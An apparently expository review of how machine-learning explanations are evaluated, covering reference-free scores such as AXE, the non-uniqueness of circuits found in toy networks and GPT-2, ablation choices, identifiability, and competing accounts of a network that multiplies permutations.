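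Changing the background population, by contrast, changes the question. One variant of SHAP replaces the background with a summary made by K-means clustering, and its results vary little between runs. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, its top three features did not match those from the full background in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% for random samples of the background. The K-means results may be correct for their own comparison group, but their stability is no reason to prefer them if the question was about the full population.

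### How AXE scores an explanation

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose AXE, a reference-free score for explanations that rank features by importance. They set out three principles for such scores:

- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- **Model relativism:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
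- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs, such as those made by altering one feature of a real record.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest, ignoring whether each counts for or against the decision.
2. Reduce every record in the dataset to those features.
3. Find the *k* records closest to the one being explained.
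4. Predict the model's decision on that record from its decisions on these neighbours.
5. Repeat this for the whole dataset and report how often the predictions are right.

On this view, a good explanation names the features that best predict what the model does. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on lending and criminal justice models that decide by gender or race but cause SHAP, or a similar method called LIME, to name harmless features. In all ten set-ups, AXE gave higher scores to explanations that named the protected feature (0.955 to 1) than to those that named a decoy (0.68 to 0.765). Two older scores, which measure how far the output moves when features are altered, failed in three and seven of the set-ups, respectively.

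Each of those models relied on one feature, so there was only one correct answer. For a case with two correct answers, imagine 400 loan applicants, 100 with each combination of income and default. Half of each group rents, but the model doesn't use this feature. Marta, one of the applicants, rents. Here *n* is 1, and everyone who shares the chosen feature with Marta counts as a neighbour, including Marta herself.

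| Feature ranked first | Neighbours refused under OR | Neighbours refused under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 200 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Recent default | 200 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Renting | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 |

AXE does well on the two true explanations. Under the OR rule, both get a perfect score, so AXE doesn't require choosing between them. Under the AND rule, each gets one half because neither factor was enough on its own. AXE therefore distinguishes two rules that had identical Shapley values. In effect, it estimates what Bassan and colleagues call a probabilistic sufficient reason, a set of features that preserves the decision with at least a given probability.

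The false explanation is more of a problem. Under OR, renting scores 0.75 if AXE averages the neighbours' decisions. If AXE takes a majority vote, renting gets full marks, because the model refuses most people anyway and the vote correctly predicts Marta's refusal. A feature that merely accompanies a real cause does even better. If everyone with a recent default, and nobody else, had also changed banks, "she changed banks" would score exactly as well as "she defaulted". Showing that changing banks was not the cause would require an applicant who changed banks without defaulting, and the on-manifold principle rules out inventing one. AXE would also give full marks to an explanation that said low income had counted in Marta's favour, because AXE ignores the direction of each effect.

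### Telling similar models apart

Models that make similar predictions can work in different ways, and researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) repeatedly trained models on medical and criminal-justice data and found that the SHAP values of equally accurate models often formed distinct clusters. Each explanation may be right about its own model, but an average across clusters may not describe any of the models.

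*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on AXE, argues that reference-based scores hide such differences. Suppose one model weights two features 0.7 and 0.3, and a similar model weights them 0.5 and 0.3. A score that checks only the order and sign of the features gives any explanation the same mark for both models. AXE can give it different marks when the models' predictions differ, because it uses each model's own predictions.

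But AXE uses no other information about the model. If every applicant on file had either both problems or neither, the OR and AND rules would make identical decisions, and AXE would give any explanation the same score under both. Marta would not know whether fixing one problem was enough.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes a newer, more demanding reference-free test. The test adds up the effects an explanation assigns to each feature and checks how well the total reproduces the model's output on new data. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and found that two established measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged versions better scores.

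The OR rule refuses 75% of the 400 applicants, including 100% of those with a low income and 50% of those with a good one. The figures for default are the same. Adding the two effects to the average predicts refusal rates of 125% for people with both problems, 75% for people with one and 25% for people with neither. The true rates are 100%, 100% and 0%. Such a sum accounts for exactly two thirds of the variation in the decisions under either the OR rule or the AND rule. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other sum of separate effects can account for more when features are independent, as they are here. The explanation loses a third of the marks even though every effect it lists is correct, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce an OR or AND rule.

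## Many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour

The tests of Marta's loan refusal used only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not distinguish between two rules that made identical decisions about everyone on file. Looking inside the model might help, because two rules can reach the same decisions by different steps. Researchers who do this usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, and then work out what each piece computes.

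*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this procedure leads to a single explanation. It used networks small enough to search exhaustively and fixed both the question and the form of the answer, so explanatory pluralism could not account for any differences between explanations.

### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. An engineer can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as:

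- **Formula 1:** (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*)
- **Formula 2:** (*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (*y* AND NOT *x*)

| *x* | *y* | *x* OR *y* | NOT (*x* AND *y*) | *x* AND NOT *y* | *y* AND NOT *x* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate steps can differ. When both inputs are 0, one of Formula 1's intermediate gates is on, while both of Formula 2's are off. So "the network uses Formula 1" is a claim about values inside the network.

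Méloux and colleagues searched for such explanations in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits with zero error.

They then tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, which requires a mapping that translates ranges of activation into 0 or 1. A mapping is consistent if running part of the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then applying the gate. The perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

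The algorithm-first search starts with a formula and looks for neurons that behave like its gates when someone interferes with them. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain neuron stands for "*x* OR *y*" in Formula 1. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as (1, 1), and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as (0, 0), but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
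3. Make the same swap in the formula. The OR gate is now 1 and the other gate is still 1, so the formula gives 1.
4. Check whether the network also gives 1.

This is a demanding test because the network normally gives 0 for both these inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all source and base pairs, here 4 × 4 = 16, for which the network and the formula agree after the swap. A mapping is perfect if every gate has an accuracy of 1. With only two candidate formulas, Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings that were both perfect and minimal, including some for each formula. Requiring mappings to be minimal keeps near-duplicates out of the count.

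### How different are these explanations?

That makes 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, and the paper calls most of them incompatible. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition is too broad, because many such pairs can be true together.

Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit from another XOR network. One neuron computes NOT (*x* AND *y*) in some of them and NOT (*x* OR *y*) in others. They report that the neuron's activation is above 0.321 when both inputs are off, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one is on, and below −0.003 when both are on. A researcher who counts every activation above −0.003 as 1 gets the first gate, and one who counts only those above 0.321 as 1 gets the second. Both descriptions of the neuron are true. They conflict only over which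 difference in activation matters to the rest of the network, and a consistency check can't settle that because it doesn't change anything inside the network.

The algorithm-first results for that network are similar. Of 56 possible formulas for XOR, four mapped perfectly onto the network. All four use the same two facts, whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is, and differ only in negations and redundant steps. Several mappings differ in which of two neurons represents "at least one input is on", but both neurons can carry that information at once.

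The totals therefore overstate the disagreement. Still, passing these tests doesn't establish that a circuit or algorithm is the only one that explains the behaviour. Some tests are also much more selective than others. In a set of networks that each learned one logic gate, Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 107,000 consistent circuit interpretations per network but only about 10 perfect minimal mappings.

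Larger networks had more explanations. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The number of explanations fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, up to four gates, and didn't change significantly beyond that. Networks with fewer spare neurons may have less room for duplicates. Language models are far larger than these toy networks but also learn far more tasks, so it's unclear from these results which effect will be stronger.

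Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. They could not search the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The full network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. However, the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network.

### Two circuits in GPT-2

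In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2, a small language model that researchers often use for such work. GPT-2's main components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons. An edge carries one component's output to a later component, and a circuit is a set of edges.

The main task was indirect object identification. Given "After Alice and Bob had lunch, Bob gave the bill to", the model should continue with "Alice". A circuit gets a prompt right if it assigns the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing scores about 50%.

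To find a circuit, Chen and colleagues give each edge *e* an adjustable number *l*(*e*), which a function σ turns into a probability of keeping that edge. An algorithm then adjusts these numbers to minimise a total penalty with four parts. The penalty rises if the circuit gets the task wrong, if it has many edges, if the rest of the model can still do the task without it, or if it reuses edges from a set *R* that belongs to circuits already found. The last part is the overlap penalty:

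overlap(*R*) = (1 / number of edges in the model) × Σ σ(*l*(*e*)), summed over the edges *e* in *R*.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, they found pairs of circuits that scored 91% to 100% and shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges. The circuits share many more components than edges, so they differ mainly in how the components are connected.

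When Chen and colleagues remove circuit A, the model does no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges are still in place. So B can do the task when every other edge is set to zero, but it does not keep the model working when only A is removed. This differs from Marta's low income and her default, either of which is enough for a refusal without the other. Either some of the 96 edges that B shares with A are crucial, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with it.

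### The three-edge circuit

Shared edges seem to matter a great deal. After 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the circuits for this task had only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Yet when Chen and colleagues narrowed their circuits down to 11 shared edges, those edges alone scored over 90%, and three of them scored 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, to one attention head in a late layer, to the output. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%.

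The percentage of shared edges is therefore a poor measure of how different two circuits are, because it gives every edge the same weight. Three edges can reproduce most of the behaviour, while over a thousand others add the last 13 points.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, though removing any two cuts it to about 31%. They also split the prompts by word order, into those that begin "Alice and Bob" and those that begin "Bob and Alice". For each order they found small, accurate circuits that contained none of the three edges. When they searched for one circuit that handled both orders without these edges, none scored above 80%. Whether the three edges are necessary therefore depends on what is being explained, and the question of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects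 may be too vague to have one answer.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that low-overlap circuits exist under certain assumptions:

- Every component adds its contribution to a running total, with the model's normalisation steps left out.
- The effects of edges on the output are approximately linear over the test prompts, so the effects of several edges add up.
- The full model's preferred answer leads by some margin γ, and removing edges changes every answer's score by less than γ/2, so the preferred answer stays in front.
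- Two sets of edges with low overlap make almost the same total contribution.

The last assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so the proof supports it with a counting argument. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable totals, some circuits must share a total. To get a pair with low overlap, the average number of circuits per total must also exceed the number that overlap heavily with any given circuit.

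The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Chen and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions mild, which seems generous because linear approximations work best for small changes, and circuits A and B each leave out about 96% of the model's edges. The counting argument also works only for a limited number of test prompts. The proof counts each attention head and each MLP as one edge, so the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The proof's upper limit on the number of distinguishable totals at least doubles with every prompt. With 156 prompts, this limit is at least as large as the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match.

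### One mechanism or several?

Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They searched for a circuit three times for each combination of model and condition, which gave them 75 circuits.

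Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but this is weak evidence that the models copy them in different ways. Adding the edges found for only one condition to those common to all conditions improved accuracy almost as much on the other conditions as on that one. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing with only the edges found in all five. Repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches, although the circuits worked equally well on each other's test data.

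To check that the test could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models with two known mechanisms. One cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from a memorised table". Six models passed a separate check that the two rules used different components.

| | Copying words of different frequencies | Copying or using a memorised table |
|---|---|---|
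| Edges shared by circuits for the same condition | 39% to 80% | 79% |
| Edges shared by circuits for different conditions | 37% to 76% | 21% |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges to other conditions, relative to their own | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The procedure detects different mechanisms when they produce different answers, but it would be less likely to detect two that produce the same answers, because a circuit for either would work on all the inputs. The better evidence for a single copying mechanism is that the shared edges include the attention heads already known to do this kind of copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results support the claims that searches are unstable and circuits are not unique, but leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways.

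Their result means that low overlap alone is not evidence of two mechanisms. But it doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B are one mechanism either. It came from circuits found without an overlap penalty, which shared at least 37% of their combined edges on average, while A and B shared 4.1%.

### Does setting activations to zero create extra circuits?

Researchers test a circuit by altering the contributions of the parts outside it. Zero ablation sets these contributions to zero, while resampling, also called interchange ablation, replaces them with values from a different input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

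The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and measured the margin by which the right answer's score exceeded the wrong one's. Setting the selected neurons to zero cut this margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions.

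Both results are correct, because they compare the neurons' activity with different alternatives. Zero ablation shows that the model's answer depends on these neurons staying at roughly their usual level. Resampling shows that they carry little or no information about which capital is the right answer. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the neurons store "Paris".

Zero ablation also seems to increase the number of different circuits a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran two older search methods several times on the indirect object task.

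| Search method | What they changed | Edges in every circuit, out of all edges found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removed edges carry zero | 302 of 6,951 (4%) |
| ACDC | Removed edges carry values from an altered prompt | 174 of 608 (29%) |
| Edge Pruning | The circuit must get the task right | 35 of 644 (5%) |
| Edge Pruning | The circuit must match all the model's output probabilities | 226 of 787 (29%) |

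With ACDC, replacing zeros with realistic values made the circuits much more alike, even though the zero-ablation circuits were about six times as large and should have overlapped more by chance. But zero ablation cannot fully explain the low overlap, because Edge Pruning used replacement values in both rows and its circuits still had little in common when they only had to get the task right. Requiring circuits to match more of the model's behaviour removed some of the alternatives.

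Yavuz also found alternative circuits without setting activations to zero. Three models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is (Simba). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the switch. Such pairs occurred in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cut-off between less and more sure after seeing some of the data, but it suggests that some circuits look interchangeable only because the model was already close to changing its answer.

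### Benchmarks that expect one circuit

Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods often assume a single right answer. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds. Some, including ones based on a tool called Tracr, use networks with a planted circuit and score a method by how closely its result matches that circuit. Others, such as MIB, give higher scores to circuits that preserve performance with fewer components.

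If a matching benchmark used circuit A as its answer key, circuit B would contain only 96 of the 1,158 expected edges, or 8%, despite its perfect accuracy. A benchmark that rewards small size would score A above B because A has 131 fewer edges, but this difference is no reason to think that A describes GPT-2 more accurately. Size can still be useful when it measures something specific, such as the length of a proof about the network.

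Planted circuits remain useful for checking whether a method can find a known mechanism. Assuming that a trained language model also has only one circuit for a given behaviour causes problems. Multiple-reference scoring worked for the junk-mail filter but is not practical here. A network with six hidden neurons already has 85 acceptable circuits, and nobody can list them all for GPT-2.

Scores without a reference can instead be too permissive. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions with and without these rejected edges. Keeping the rejected edges raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, so edges outside the explanation sometimes accounted for most of the score.

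### Proposed remedies

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one circuit. They also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest three other approaches.

One response is to apply causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, more strictly. In its full form, the theory requires an explanation to account for every part of the network's state and to justify leaving anything out. An explanation that places "at least one input is on" in one neuron would then have to include the other neuron that carries the same information, or justify omitting it. This would turn some apparent rivals into parts of a single, more complete explanation.

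Another option is to state what the explanation is for. If an engineer only wants to predict or control the network, several circuits may serve equally well, and the engineer doesn't need to choose between them. This is reasonable as long as nobody later presents a circuit that was good enough for control as a description of how the network normally works.

The remaining suggestion is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The tests have to differ in kind because some can miss a problem. Yavuz's neurons, for example, passed the comparison with random neurons and carried over to new questions, and only resampling revealed the problem.

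*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that interpretability methods can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. The title compares this to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using a standard analysis, found apparent responses to their emotions. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, which call for different remedies.

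| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the sample or settings | New words from the same frequency band lead to a different circuit | Repeat the search and report the variation |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No sum of separate effects reproduces Marta's OR rule | Report the remaining error and permit other kinds of explanation |
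| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two accounts each claim to give the only algorithm in the XOR network, and both pass every test | Run more discriminating tests, or report all the explanations that remain |
| Mismatch: the measurement does not support the claim | Zeroing 12 neurons lowers the score for "Paris", so someone concludes that they store "Paris" | Compare with a suitable control, such as values from other questions |

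Once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, the paper calls the task identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences they have agreed do not matter. With interchange intervention accuracy, for example, the questions are what happens after each possible swap, and the score is 1 minus the share of wrong answers. Better statistics can reduce estimation error, but they cannot make a non-identifiable task identifiable.

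Researchers can make a task more identifiable in two ways. When several explanations fit the same data because the permitted kinds of explanation are too flexible, researchers can restrict which kinds are permitted. When the network has several sufficient pathways, asking further questions helps more, usually through more targeted interventions. Neither method is certain to leave only one explanation. If two neurons play exactly symmetrical roles, an explanation that names one is as simple as an explanation that names the other, so researchers can't use simplicity to choose between them. In that case, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit rather than an arbitrary one.

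## Three accounts of one network that multiplies permutations

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers can sometimes combine them instead of choosing one or listing them all. This happened with a small network that learns to multiply permutations, which three groups of researchers explained in three different ways. The last group also scored the explanations without an answer key, by measuring how much each one helped the group prove about the network's accuracy.

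### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation is a way of rearranging things. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order of the swaps matters. The six permutations of three cards form a group, which roughly means that combining any two of them gives one of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each can be undone by one of the six.

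Two of the six permutations, doing nothing and swapping the first two cards, leave the last card where it is. These two form a smaller group, called a subgroup. If we follow each of them with a swap of the last two cards, we get ACB and BCA. The two permutations that produce these orders form a coset of the subgroup, and both put card C in the middle. Cosets of this kind sort permutations by where one particular card goes.

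A representation assigns every permutation a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For three cards, the corners of an equilateral triangle can stand for the three places. Swapping two places reflects the triangle, moving every card along by one rotates it, and each of these movements has a 2 × 2 matrix. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller ones. The sign representation assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

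The network works with the 120 permutations of five objects. It receives two of them, *x* and *y*, and has to name the permutation that results from applying *y* first and then *x*. There are 14,400 possible pairs. Each neuron *i* has a number *l* for every possible *x* and a number *r* for every possible *y*. It adds the two and replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU. Every candidate answer *z* then gets a score:

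score(*z*) = *c*(*z*) + Σ *u*ᵢ(*z*) × ReLU[*l*ᵢ(*x*) + *r*ᵢ(*y*)],

where *c* and *u* are also learned numbers and the sum runs over all the neurons. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

### Matrices, cosets and sets of vectors

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representations, in three steps:

1. Turn *x* and *y* into matrices.
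2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each candidate *z*, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes *z*, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

When *z* is the right answer, the remaining matrix is the one that changes nothing, which has the largest diagonal sum, or trace. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for doing nothing, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the traces of two irreducible representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores.

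Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron's *l* and *r* take only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, one neuron checks whether object 5 ends up in place 1. Permutation *y* moves object 5 to some place, which *r* records. Permutation *x* then moves the contents of some place into place 1, and *l* records which place they came from.

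| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, if *y* moves object 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *l*, if *x* moves this place's contents to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, meaning object 5 ends up in place 1. So if the neuron fires, object 5 must be somewhere else, and the neuron lowers the scores of candidates that put it in place 1. The neuron also doesn't fire when the total is below zero, so the network needs more neurons with other values to cover those cases. There are 25 combinations of object and place, which together are enough to identify any permutation.

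Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of multiplying signs. They argued that the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer. The match is exact for the standard representation, where the trace is the number of objects that the candidate puts in the right place, minus 1. Scores that follow the trace therefore support both accounts equally.

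*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a structure that explains both observations. A representation's matrices can permute a set of vectors, as a rotation or reflection permutes the corners of the triangle. For the standard representation of five objects, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. On this account, a neuron's *l* and *r* record where one of these vectors lands along a fixed direction. In the object-5 neuron, the five vectors lie at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along that direction, and *r* has the opposite sign so that matching positions cancel.

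This account also describes how the neurons work together. There is at least one neuron for each pair of vectors, all the neurons for one set measure along the same direction, and each neuron's *u* follows from the same pair of vectors. For the standard representation, Wu and colleagues prove that under these conditions no wrong answer can outscore the right one, whichever direction the network has learned.

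### How the accounts fit together

A neuron's *l* is a list of 120 numbers. Chughtai and colleagues observed that this list is a combination of the entries of a single irreducible representation's matrices, and Stander and colleagues observed that it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a list has both properties if and only if it records the position of a vector from one of their sets, provided that some permutation other than the identity leaves the vector in place.

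Neither of the first two properties implies the other. If we add 1 to every value of *l* in the object-5 neuron, the list is still constant on cosets, but it now mixes two representations, the standard one and the constant one. The trace comes from a single representation but isn't constant on these cosets, because it reaches its maximum only for the permutation that changes nothing.

Both earlier observations were therefore true but incomplete, and someone who used either paper as an answer key would have marked down a correct observation from the other. The papers' larger claims are harder to reconcile. Chughtai and colleagues said that the neurons multiply matrices but did not explain how, while Stander and colleagues said that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the network. The new account supplies details missing from both.

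It also explains the earlier finding that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has ten members instead of five, so a full set of pairs needs 100 neurons instead of 25. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained had 128 neurons in all.

### Turning an account into a proof

To score the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A researcher turns an account into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the account is false, so a bad account can produce a low minimum but never one above the true accuracy. The method scores an account on how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and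 how quickly the program runs. A record of the program's steps is a mathematical proof of the guarantee, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

Both parts are necessary. Anyone can run the network on all 14,400 pairs and get its exact accuracy without understanding anything about it. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), an interview, Gross points out that if explanations are scored only on faithfulness, the whole network gets a perfect score as an explanation of itself. It gets no credit under the compact-proof approach, because checking it takes as long as brute force.

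The program for the permutation network has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on the margin, the amount by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the best wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on the error, the amount by which differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
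4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the error.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer 10 points and the best wrong answer 6, a margin of 4. If the real network can score the right answer at most 1 point lower and any wrong answer at most 1.5 points higher, the error is at most 2.5. The right answer then gets at least 9 points and every wrong answer at most 7.5, so the real network must be correct. If the error limit were 5, the pair wouldn't count, even though the real network might still get it right.

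The account based on sets of vectors makes the margin quick to find. In the idealised network, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run of the network is enough. The error limit adds up the possible effects of differences in *u*, in the neurons' activations and in *c*. To find the limit, the program must still calculate the activations for every pair, but it doesn't have to score 120 candidates each time.

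### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force guaranteed an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The program based on sets of vectors guaranteed an average of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, and the one based on cosets guaranteed 0% every time. The coset program's idealised networks had positive margins, but the error limits were larger than those margins.

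The average of 50.4% is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Inspecting the failures showed Wu and colleagues that many of the networks did not fit their account, even though they had seemed to work in the same way. In some, the neurons did not all measure along the same direction, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That figure makes the proof look somewhat better than it should, since the researchers found these two problems by studying the networks on which the proof had failed.

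The account did worse on other groups. By the same criteria, it failed to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five objects.

### Why interventions did not settle it

Stander and colleagues had already tested the coset account by interfering with their networks, and each test came out as they expected. For example, they expected *l* and *r* to still cancel if both changed sign, but not if only one did. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron would fire whenever its total was not zero.

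Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add whole numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of this group are the whole group and the one containing only 0. A network can't sort the numbers into useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of it.

| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
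| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange *l* and *r* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of *l* only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects differ in size, but each intervention changed accuracy in the same direction in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value result especially telling, because the network became more confident in its right answers and the matrix account did not predict this. Wu and colleagues explain this increase in confidence without cosets. ReLU(*s*) equals half of *s* plus half of its absolute value. The half-*s* terms cancel out over all the neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles what remains.

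A successful prediction supports an account only if its rivals would have predicted something else. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the account gained little support by passing them. By contrast, according to Wu and colleagues, a compact proof with a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an account, but one with a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against it.

### What a guarantee of 0% means

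All 100 networks had the coset pattern, yet the coset account scored 0%. The account based on sets of vectors scored 50.4%, although it fitted only 55 of the networks. The score from a compact proof therefore depends on how complete an account is as well as whether it is true. For example, many values of *l* and *r* cancel when they should, but some also nearly cancel when they shouldn't, which would lead to wrong answers. The coset account doesn't specify which values the network has learned, so the program has to allow for bad ones.

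In the interview, Gross compares this requirement to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison. He says most existing explanations of neural networks do very badly by this standard, but may still succeed at the more modest aim of finding how a network *could* produce a behaviour.

The score also depends on who writes the program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no formal procedure turns an informal account into a proof, and that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been stricter than necessary. They wrote the programs for both their own account and the rival coset account, so a better coset program might have scored above 0%. The running time excludes the work of finding the account, which included running the search for sets of vectors several times for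 each network and keeping the result with the best guarantee. The choice of what to prove also matters. When they tried to prove a limit on the network's loss, which also reflects how confident the network is, they got no meaningful result.

### Later work and larger models

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, show why part of this structure appears. They prove that, from almost any random starting point, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (and its mirror image, if it has a separate one). They also prove that the neuron's three lists of numbers line up much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof applies to networks that square each neuron's total instead of using ReLU, are trained on every pair and start with very small outputs. It supports Chughtai and colleagues' observation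 and part of the newer account, but it doesn't establish that the vectors form the sets that produce cosets.

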